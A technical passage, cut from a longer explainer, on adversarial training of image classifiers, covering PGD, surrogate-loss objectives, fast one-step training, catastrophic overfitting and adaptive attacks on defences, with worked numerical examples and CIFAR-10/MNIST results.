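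This justifies the training loop, which treats the worst altered input as an ordinary training example.

In the linear example with $\epsilon = 0.2$, the worst input is $(0.1, 0.4, 0.2)$. One gradient step of size 1 on that input changes the weights to about $(2.05, -0.79, 0.61)$ and raises the worst-case margin from $-0.10$ to $0.01$. The same step on the unaltered input changes them to about $(2.11, -0.93, 0.64)$ and raises the worst-case margin only to $-0.03$, so the worst input is still misclassified. Both steps raise the clean margin from 0.60 to about 0.70, but the step on the altered input reduces the sum of the absolute weights to 3.45, while the step on the clean input increases it to 3.68. This sum determines how much an attacker can reduce the margin.

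Neural networks break the theorem's assumptions in several ways. Most of them use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. The gradient jumps where a unit switches on, so the loss is not continuously differentiable. Mądry and colleagues argue that such points make up a negligible share of the space and that training will never land on one. That is plausible for points chosen at random, but the attacker searches for a maximum, which can lie exactly at such a point. A more general version of the theorem covers such losses, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains, but it still requires a true maximiser. Without one, the computed direction may be useless, or even zero, in which case training stops making progress.

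For a deep network, nobody can be sure of having found the true maximiser. PGD, the usual search method, climbs to a local maximum, which may be lower than the global one. Mądry's group partly addresses this by shrinking the perturbation set until the alteration found is the worst one in it, so that the theorem applies to the smaller set. The step then makes progress against an attacker confined to the smaller set, but this does not guarantee progress against the attacker in the objective, who may use the whole set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and relies instead on the good results of adversarial training in practice.

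*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that a corollary derived by Mądry and colleagues is false. The corollary states that if the gradient at any maximiser isn't zero, moving the weights against it lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues proved that this loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and inferred that it falls when they move the opposite way. The inference fails when several alterations tie for the highest loss. The 2023 paper gives a counterexample and shows that moving against the gradient can increase the worst-case loss, however small the step.

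Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a very simple example. The model has a single weight $\theta$, the attacker picks $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the loss is $\theta\delta$, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every $\delta$ gives the same loss, so all are worst cases. If the search returns $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1, and a gradient descent step makes $\theta$ negative, which raises the worst-case loss.

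No direction could lower the loss in this example, because $\theta = 0$ is already the best possible weight, but the problem also arises where improvement is possible. Suppose two alterations tie for worst in a model with two weights, and their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(-2, 1)$. A step against the first gradient lowers the loss on the first alteration but raises it on the second at twice the rate, so the worst-case loss goes up. Weighting the gradients by 0.7 and 0.3 gives $(0.1, 0.3)$, and a step against that lowers both losses equally. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes more generally that making a model less sensitive to one adversarial example may leave it less robust to others.

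How often this happens in real training is less clear. Cevher reports that searches from different starting points end at clearly different alterations with similar losses. The theorem still gives the right gradient if a single alteration is the worst, even when others come close. But when alterations nearly tie, a small change in the weights can make a different one the worst, and a training step may be large enough to do this.

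Ties between maximisers do less harm when the loss is convex in the weights, as it is for the logistic model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes that the gradient at any one maximiser is then a valid subgradient, which is a generalised slope. A method that follows subgradients with shrinking steps can reach the minimum even if some steps raise the loss. The loss of a deep network isn't convex in the weights, so this argument doesn't apply there either.

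Latorre's team also proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, which uses several adversarial examples for each input to find a direction that lowers the loss on all of them. On CIFAR-10 it was more stable than PGD training and increased robustness faster in the early stages. But PGD training did better on networks that use ReLU units and batch normalisation, as most practical networks do. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why. For now, the evidence that training lowers the adversarial loss is mainly experimental. Mądry's group saw it fall steadily throughout training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

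### Six conditions for robustness

Mądry and colleagues describe a small adversarial loss as a guarantee that no allowed attack will fool the network. For cross-entropy, a short calculation makes the guarantee precise. If a classifier gets an input wrong, some other label has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct label has at most 1/2 and the loss is at least $\log 2$. An input on which any allowed alteration causes an error therefore contributes at least $\log 2$ to the adversarial risk. It follows that

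$$\text{share of inputs that an allowed attack can fool} \;\le\; \frac{\rho(\theta)}{\log 2}$$

An adversarial risk of 0.07 would mean that attackers can fool the model on at most about 10% of inputs, whatever method they use. At a risk of 0.693, the bound reaches 100% and is no longer useful.

No developer ever observes $\rho(\theta)$ itself, though. Training produces a number, the average loss on the altered training inputs that a particular search found. To get from a low value of that number to a model that gives right answers under attack, six things have to be true:

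1. The perturbation set contains what attackers will actually do. The linear classifier above withstands every change of up to 0.1 per value, which is no help against someone who changes values by 0.2.
2. The right answer is the same throughout the set. Altered inputs keep their original labels, so if an allowed change could turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, a low loss would mean that the model had learned to call some 8s 3s.
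3. The inner search finds the worst allowed input. If the search is weak, the measured loss is lower than the true worst case. This happened in one-step training, where networks learned to mask their gradients.
4. Training reaches a low value. Even the best available weights may not be good enough. When Mądry's group trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same label. No alteration can change such an answer, but it is wrong on about 90% of handwritten digits.
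5. The sample stands for the distribution. A model can resist attacks on the images in its training set and still fail under attack on new ones.
6. The loss stands for the error. Training lowers a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, while users care about how often the model is wrong.

A mathematical proof could settle some of these points. Certified robustness, for example, replaces the search for the worst input with a proof that no input in the set changes the model's answer, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well an attack searches. But no calculation on the model can establish whether the set covers what attackers will do, or whether the right answer stays the same throughout the set, because both depend on facts about the world.

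### When the surrogate loss misleads the attacker

Of the six, the link between loss and error seems the safest, because ordinary training has relied on it for decades. The error on a single input is either 0 or 1. As the weights change, it stays constant except where it jumps between those values, so its gradient can't guide training. Cross-entropy is smooth and, when divided by $\log 2$, is never less than the error, so reducing it far enough also reduces the error.

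Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that this reasoning works only for the defender. The attacker wants to raise the error, and raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error itself. In their example, the attacker can push a model towards one of two outputs. With ten labels, and with numbers filled in, the outputs could be these:

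| | Correct label | A wrong label | The other eight labels | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 11% | 9% | 10% each | 2.21 | Right |
| Output B | 49% | 51% | 0% | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses output A, where the model is unsure but still right, over output B, which is a real adversarial example. The gap between the two losses grows with the number of labels, because the probability of the correct label in output A shrinks towards zero and its loss rises without limit, while the loss in output B stays near 0.7.

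The same thing can happen with a complete classifier. Robey's group use a linear one with two input values and three labels, whose scores are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input is $(0, -1)$, the correct label is the first, and the attacker may move the input by a distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest if the attacker moves straight up to $(0, -0.2)$. The scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right, with a loss of 0.97. Moving diagonally to about $(0.57, -0.43)$ gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly chooses the third label, although the loss is only 0.92. The first move raises the scores of both wrong labels relative to the correct one, but not enough to cause an error. The second raises only the third label's relative score, and by enough to overtake the correct label.

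From this Robey and his co-authors conclude that the surrogate loss "voids all guarantees" on robustness, which goes too far, because a low maximum loss still guarantees robustness if the other conditions hold. In both examples the highest cross-entropy in the set is well above $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If training had pushed it below that value, the set could not have contained any adversarial examples, including the ones that the attacker did not choose.

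Their objection matters when the adversarial loss stays high, because lowering it then doesn't necessarily reduce errors under attack. The loss usually stays high on CIFAR-10, where PGD fooled Mądry's best network on more than half of the test images. Testing with cross-entropy can also make a model look more robust than it is.

### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

As a remedy, Robey and colleagues give the two sides different objectives. The defender still minimises cross-entropy. The attacker instead maximises the largest lead that any wrong label $j$ has over the correct label $y$, where $f_\theta(x)_j$ is the model's score for label $j$:

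$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)}\ \max_{j\neq y}\ \big(f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big)$$

If the largest lead that an allowed alteration can give a wrong label is positive, the altered input is an adversarial example; otherwise the input has none. Maximising the lead therefore solves the attacker's real problem, and the attacker can use gradient methods because the scores change smoothly almost everywhere. The game is no longer zero-sum, since the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss. It is instead a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains the solution of another with a different objective.

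Their attack, BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), runs a separate search for each wrong label and keeps the alteration with the largest lead. CIFAR-10 requires nine searches per image, so training with BETA takes considerably more computation than PGD training. Each search can still get stuck below the true maximum, so the new objective still requires a good search.

The team trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with both methods. They tested the version that did best on held-out images during training and the final version.

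| Training | Clean accuracy, best version | 40-step PGD, best version | 40-step PGD, final version | APGD, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% |

APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Under APGD, the best models saved during 10-step PGD and 10-step BETA training are about equally robust. BETA's clear advantage is that its final model is about as robust as its best one, so it avoids robust overfitting, the late fall in robust test accuracy that affects PGD training. If cross-entropy had been a seriously misleading objective for the attacker, correcting it should also have raised the peak robust accuracy.

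There is some direct evidence that cross-entropy misses real adversarial examples. The best PGD-trained network kept 45.91% accuracy under 40-step PGD but 43.64% under 10-step BETA, though part of the gap may be because BETA runs nine searches per image instead of one. But on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, replacing cross-entropy with a loss by Carlini and Wagner, which also compares the correct class's score with the highest wrong one, did not lower accuracy further. Accuracy was 46.8% under 30 steps of that attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of ordinary PGD.

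Theorists disagree about whether any convex surrogate loss can avoid the problem. Such a loss would have to be calibrated, which roughly means that minimising it also minimises the error. According to Robey and colleagues, Bao and colleagues (2020) and Meunier and colleagues (2022) claimed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models under attack, while Awasthi and colleagues (2021) challenged the claim.

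The choice of objective matters less than it once did for testing a finished model. BETA's estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models available, and BETA ran about five times faster. But AutoAttack includes a version of APGD that targets one wrong label at a time, and this version alone found at least as many errors as BETA on all nine models with the same number of steps.

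## Solving the inner problem during training

Two of the six conditions for robustness concern the training loop. The inner search has to find the worst allowed input, and training has to make the loss on such inputs low. Nobody can check either condition exactly for a deep network, so the evidence comes from experiments with different searches.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard inner search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes several small FGSM steps and brings the alteration back into the perturbation set after each one. Despite its name it climbs, because descending on the negative loss is the same as ascending on the loss. For an L-infinity limit $\epsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and $K$ steps, PGD adversarial training handles each training image as follows:

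1. Draw a random starting alteration $\delta$, with each value between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at $x+\delta$.
3. Move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big)$.
4. Project $\delta$ back into the perturbation set. Under an L-infinity limit this just means clipping each value to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and each pixel of $x+\delta$ to the valid range.
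5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $K$ steps are complete.
6. Compute the loss on $x+\delta$ with the original label and update the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

In practice the algorithm does this for a whole batch of images at once and averages their gradients in the last step.

A one-pixel example shows why several steps can beat one. Suppose the pixel can change by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the loss is 1.0 when it is unchanged. To the right, the loss climbs to 1.3 at +3 and then falls to 0.5 at +8. To the left, it dips to 0.8 at −4 and then climbs to 1.6 at −8. The gradient at zero points right, so FGSM jumps to +8, where the loss is lower than at the start. PGD with a step of 2, starting from zero, moves to +2 and then back and forth across the peak, ending with a loss of about 1.2. If it starts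 at −5 instead, it reaches the maximum loss of 1.6 at −8 in two steps.

The random start can lead the search to maxima that it would miss from the clean image. Mądry and colleagues used only one start at a time for each image during training, since the algorithm draws a new one whenever it returns to that image. They used the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose, as each step moves every pixel by a known amount whether the gradient is large or tiny.

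Each step should be small enough for the search to settle near a peak in the loss, but the steps together should be long enough to cross much of the perturbation set. For CIFAR-10, Mądry's team trained with seven steps of size 2 and a perturbation limit of 8. The steps add up to 14, so a pixel value that starts at one edge of the allowed range can almost reach the other edge, 16 away. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3.

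Each PGD step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update requires one more. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate that $K$-step PGD training takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, which is about eight times as much with seven steps. On CIFAR-10, they measured 5,418 minutes for seven-step training and 780 minutes for ordinary training, a factor of about seven.

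### The loss landscape

PGD may stop at a local maximum. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and continued each run until the loss levelled off. The final losses for a given image were close together, without outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

The runs ended at different altered images, which were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set and lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Between two end points, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss therefore seems to have many separate peaks of similar height, in which case it matters little which one the search reaches.

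This led Mądry's team to conjecture that PGD is about as strong as any first-order attack, meaning any attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. If so, a network trained to withstand PGD should also withstand other first-order attacks. Their MNIST network gave some support for this, keeping 94.0% accuracy under 40 steps of an attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss, compared with 93.2% under 40 steps of ordinary PGD.

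The team acknowledged that the conjecture does not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss. Random restarts can easily miss a maximum that is reachable from only a tiny region. If one starting point in a million led to an input with much higher loss, 100,000 restarts would miss it about 90% of the time. Because the restarts all use the same method, misleading gradients around an image can also make them all fail. The conjecture does not cover attackers who use something other than gradients.

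PGD runs that reach similar losses can still lead to different classifications. One run of 40-step PGD left the MNIST network with 93.2% accuracy, but the best of 20 runs per image reduced it to 90.4%, so the restarts found errors that a single run had missed on nearly 3% of the images. When an image is close to the decision boundary, a slightly higher maximum of the loss can be enough to change the predicted label.

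### Network size and the results of 2017

Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects the loss that training can reach. They started with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubled its size. (A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image.) The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. As the networks grew, the adversarial loss fell.

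On CIFAR-10 the team compared an ordinary residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary width, clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary width, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Ten times as wide, clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Ten times as wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

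Under PGD training, the wider network gained almost eight points of clean accuracy but only about two points of robust accuracy, which suggests that the extra capacity mostly helped recover accuracy on clean images.

The large MNIST network did much better, with 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% under the paper's hardest attack, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 starts. Later attacks lowered the robust accuracy of both this network and the CIFAR-10 network somewhat further. By the $\log 2$ bound from the previous section, even the paper's own figures imply an adversarial risk on test images of at least about 0.38 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.07 for the MNIST network. The CIFAR-10 risk is far too high for a useful guarantee, partly because robustness on training images carries over poorly to new ones.

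The weights of the MNIST network suggest one reason for the gap. Only three of its 32 first-layer filters affected the output, and each had a single nonzero weight. They worked as thresholds, ignoring any pixel below a certain brightness. In most MNIST digits the pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a change of 0.3 leaves a black pixel at 0.3 or less and a white one at 0.7 or more. A threshold between those values removes most of the alteration, but colour photographs have no such easy cut-off.

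Thresholds alone do not make a network robust. When the team built these features into networks by hand and trained them without adversarial examples, PGD made the networks misclassify every test image.

### Why training on FGSM alone failed

One-step training is much faster than PGD training, but it had worked poorly. Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at the usual limit of 8/255. During testing, it correctly classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM examples, or 95.0% when FGSM started from a small random alteration. Its accuracy on examples made with seven PGD steps was 0.0%.

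The higher accuracy on FGSM examples than on clean images is a case of label leaking, in which the network learns to infer the correct label from the alteration. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same effect on ImageNet. Mądry's team add that FGSM produces such a narrow range of alterations that a network can overfit to them. The problem is milder when the alterations are limited to a smaller size, because the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples.

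Their transfer tests suggest that different networks learn a similar pattern. When they made FGSM examples on an independently trained copy of the wide FGSM-trained network, the original classified 92.2% of them correctly, again better than on clean images. It classified 93.6% of the examples from the narrower FGSM-trained network correctly. PGD examples made on the same independently trained copy reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

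### Free and one-step adversarial training

Researchers still wanted to avoid the computation PGD requires. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that PGD training discards useful results. A single backward pass on an altered image can give the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, because the two calculations share terms of the chain rule, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. The "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues uses both gradients from every pass to update the weights and the alteration together.

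Each pass updates the alteration only once, so the algorithm trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row. On each repetition, it adds a full step of size $\epsilon$ to the previous alteration and clips the result. It divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total number of model updates the same as in ordinary training. It starts each new batch with the alteration left over from the previous batch.

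Unlike PGD, free training changes the weights between attack steps, so it never completes a search against a fixed network. It still worked about as well on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 min |
| Free, $m=2$ | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 min |
| Free, $m=4$ | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 min |
| Free, $m=8$ | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 min |
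| Free, $m=10$ | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 min |

Five runs with $m=8$ gave almost the same results, so the match with PGD training was not due to chance. On ImageNet, the method produced a network with 40% accuracy under PGD after about two days on four graphics processors. Two earlier groups had used 53 and 128 graphics processors.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, asked why free training works when FGSM training fails, although both take full-size single steps. They suspected that the starting point mattered, since FGSM starts from the clean image and free training starts from an existing alteration. They trained with a single FGSM step from a random start, which takes one pass to compute the alteration and one to update the weights, about twice the computation of ordinary training.

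They also borrowed general methods for faster training from DAWNBench, a competition to train networks quickly. These include varying the learning rate in a cycle and using less precise arithmetic. With these methods, and a test attack of 50 PGD steps from each of ten starts, they obtained these results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
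| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| Free, $m=8$ | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

A shorter run reached 45% in six minutes. On ImageNet, with a limit of 2/255, one-step training took 12 hours to reach 43%, compared with 50 hours for free training.

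Wong and colleagues call their method as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the 45.8% that Mądry's team published, but PGD training scores more than four points higher in Wong and colleagues' own table. They also compare their training time of six minutes with 80 hours for the original PGD training, but most of that difference does not come from the attack. The DAWNBench methods alone cut PGD training to 69 minutes, though on a different network. The single step accounts for a further factor of about six.

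### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0.00% show the main danger of one-step training, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack it trains on. Stopping before the collapse saved some robustness. The network whose training attacks started from the clean image kept 38.86% accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

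The usual training curves do not reveal this failure. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and tested it after every epoch. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while the network continued to resist FGSM. In a repeat run with more frequent checks, the fall took only about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% as accuracy under PGD dropped from 44% to 11%.

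Clean accuracy rises because the training attack no longer fools the network, which is then effectively training on clean images. A weak multi-step test can also miss the collapse in robustness. Measured robust accuracy rose to 86% under PGD with only three steps of 2/255. One-step training therefore requires regular testing with a longer attack.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trace the collapse to FGSM's assumption that the loss is linear throughout the perturbation set. If the gradient changes direction between the clean image and the edge of the set, the step may produce a harmless input, as in the one-pixel example, and training on that input does little to improve robustness.

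A random start might seem to help by making the adversarial examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that variety isn't crucial and that the random start helps mainly by making the alterations shorter. Suppose the gradient points upwards for some pixel, whatever the starting value. With a step of $\epsilon$, a pixel that starts above zero ends at the full $\epsilon$ after clipping, while one that starts below zero ends somewhere between 0 and $\epsilon$. The mean squared change is then

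$$\tfrac12\epsilon^2 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\epsilon^2 = \tfrac23\epsilon^2$$

so the alteration as a whole is about 18% shorter than with plain FGSM. With Wong's preferred step of $1.25\epsilon$ it is about 11% shorter. With a step of $2\epsilon$, every pixel ends at the full limit and the shortening disappears. That is the setting in which Wong's random-start training collapsed. Plain FGSM training with a step of 4/255 also avoids collapse on CIFAR-10, according to *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023), even without a random start.

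If this explanation is right, the random start should stop working once the perturbation set is large enough. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% accuracy under PGD attack after random-start training, compared with 30.65% after ten-step PGD training. Pan's measurements also fit the explanation. The FGSM and PGD directions began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, and their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over that period.

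### Remedies

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the input gradients at the clean image and at a randomly altered copy point in different directions. The penalty encourages the local linearity that FGSM needs, but it takes extra computation.

Other remedies change the attack. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes two. One tries several points along the FGSM step instead of always taking the full step. The other, N-FGSM, adds stronger noise and omits the clipping. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) starts each image's single step with the alteration saved for that image earlier in training. This is a better starting point, but it requires storing an alteration for every training image.

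You and Lee leave the attack alone and change the loss used for the weight update. Write $f(x)$ for the network's scores on the clean image. Their loss is

$$L(f(x)) + \big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)^\top\nabla_f L(f(x)) + \tfrac14\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2$$

The bound is never smaller than the ordinary loss at $x+\delta$, and it penalises large changes in the scores. Adding it to existing fast methods reportedly improves robustness. However, it applies only to the alteration that the search has found, so a worse input that the search missed may have a loss above the bound.

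Pan collects results for many of these methods from a shared benchmark, all with the same CIFAR-10 network and limit of 8/255. The figures are averages over several runs under AutoAttack.

| Training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% |
| Free | 44.34% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% |
| FGSM from stored alterations | 49.89% |
| PGD | 44.33% |
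| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% |

The benchmark tests the saved version of each network that did best on held-out images, so even plain FGSM scores well above zero. Scores for random-start training had a standard deviation of more than five points between runs. Several fast methods beat plain PGD training, but averaging the network's weights over training adds about six points to PGD's score and puts it ahead of every fast method in the table. The time saving has also shrunk. Pan reports about two hours for PGD training and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest fast methods that need only two passes.

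A method that works at a perturbation limit of 8/255 may fail at a larger one. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports training CIFAR-10 networks at 16/255, where GradAlign collapsed in all three runs. Developers of new fast methods still have to show that theirs avoid the problem. *SORA* (2026), for example, includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for this purpose.

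### Competing explanations

A curved loss explains why the one-step search fails, but not why the failure is so sudden or what the network learns instead. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, blame a mismatch between the gradient and the L-infinity limit. They measure how many pixels matter to a gradient $g$ with a participation ratio:

$$\text{PR}_1(g) = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

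The ratio is 4 for a gradient of $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, because all four values matter equally, and about 1.06 for $(1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)$. In the second case, FGSM still changes all four pixels by the full amount, although three of the slopes are almost zero and could easily change sign during the step. Mehouachi and Jabari argue that collapse occurs when gradients become this concentrated. They therefore adjust the norm during training so that pixels with tiny slopes move less in such cases.

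As evidence, they report that one-step training collapsed under an L-infinity limit of 8/255 but stayed stable under an L2 limit of 32/255. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because, on CIFAR-10, an alteration that uses the full L-infinity limit is nearly 14 times as long as their L2 limit allows. The loss is likely to be much closer to linear over the shorter distance, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation predicts the same result. The experiments with intermediate norms are better evidence because they vary the shape of the limit more gradually. Norms close to L-infinity delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, while norms closer to L2 prevented it but made the model somewhat less robust.

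Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, studies "abnormal" adversarial examples, which backfire and fail to mislead the network, like the FGSM step to +8 in the one-pixel example. Lin argues that training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Suppressing them prevented the collapse, which suggests that they help cause it.

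Zhao and colleagues compare the collapsed network to one with a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network later gives a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. Zhao's team propose that FGSM does something similar by accident, because its alterations contain a pattern specific to each class, which the network learns to recognise instead of becoming robust. This is similar to label leaking, and it is consistent with the high accuracy of Mądry's networks on FGSM examples made with other FGSM-trained networks.

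To test the idea, they penalised patterns shared by the alterations of the same class. At 16/255, this raised the final accuracy of random-start training under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 14.76%. They also found that collapsed networks contain a few unusually large weights, and penalising these prevented collapse in all three runs. One epoch of training on clean images, a standard way to remove a backdoor, also restored robustness, but they report that collapse tends to return as fast training continues.

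Some of their measurements fit the backdoor comparison less well. The alterations for different classes were distinct in the healthy network but overlapped in the collapsed one. If each class had a strong pattern of its own, they should have been easy to tell apart after the collapse. The alterations within a class were also less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training. Zhao's team suggest that PGD finds more meaningful directions, and that the class pattern may be only a small part of each alteration. The penalties help, but possibly for reasons unrelated to backdoors.

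Pan asks instead why training doesn't correct the problem. Pan kept a moving average of the weights during each run, and this average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed 69% to 77% of the robustness to PGD but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%. Because the loss changes so little, gradient descent does almost nothing to move the weights back.

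This explanation is compatible with the others. A curved loss or a class pattern could make the FGSM examples harmless, and the training loss on those examples would then no longer reflect the drop in robustness.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever held-out accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. On CIFAR-10, a new fast method collapsed in two of four runs without this rule and in none of four with it. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with the rule was 50.45%, about the same as for PGD training with averaged weights. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of ten triggered the reset one epoch later and led to a final accuracy of 7.94%.

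Four runs are too few to show that the rule is reliable, and Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The rule also failed with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights. Another collapsed network kept a high held-out accuracy under ten-step PGD although it had no robustness left on the test set, so no rule based on that check would have detected the collapse.

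## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Training with PGD makes a network resist one kind of search. An attacker who obtains the finished network can study it and try any other search that the threat model allows. If another search finds inputs with much higher loss, the inner maximisation was not finding the worst allowed input, even if it seemed thorough during training.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defender has fixed every detail of the defence. The attacker uses knowledge of how the defence works and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then repairs the defence, the repaired version must be tested with a new attack designed for it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also see no point in limiting the attacker's computation to, say, a few thousand steps, because a defence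 that only increases the time needed to find adversarial examples from one second to ten does not make the network more robust.

An attack can be made stronger without adapting it to the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested an ensemble of CIFAR-10 networks trained to differ in how they rank the wrong labels. The ensemble's developers had reported 48.4% accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 0.01, but they had used a PGD attack with only ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, raising the number of steps to 250 cut it further to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%, all without using any detail of how the defence worked.

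Tramèr's team also attacked a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps the largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps up and down, and the gradient at any point describes the loss only very close to that point. Running PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. The team therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, which smooths out the jumps and leaves the overall slope. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the defence from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

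### How a defence hides its gradients

K-Winners-Take-All is a deliberate case of gradient masking. One-step training can produce masking by accident, when the network learns gradients that point in harmless directions. Athalye and colleagues call masking that comes from the design of the defence "obfuscated gradients" and distinguish three forms.

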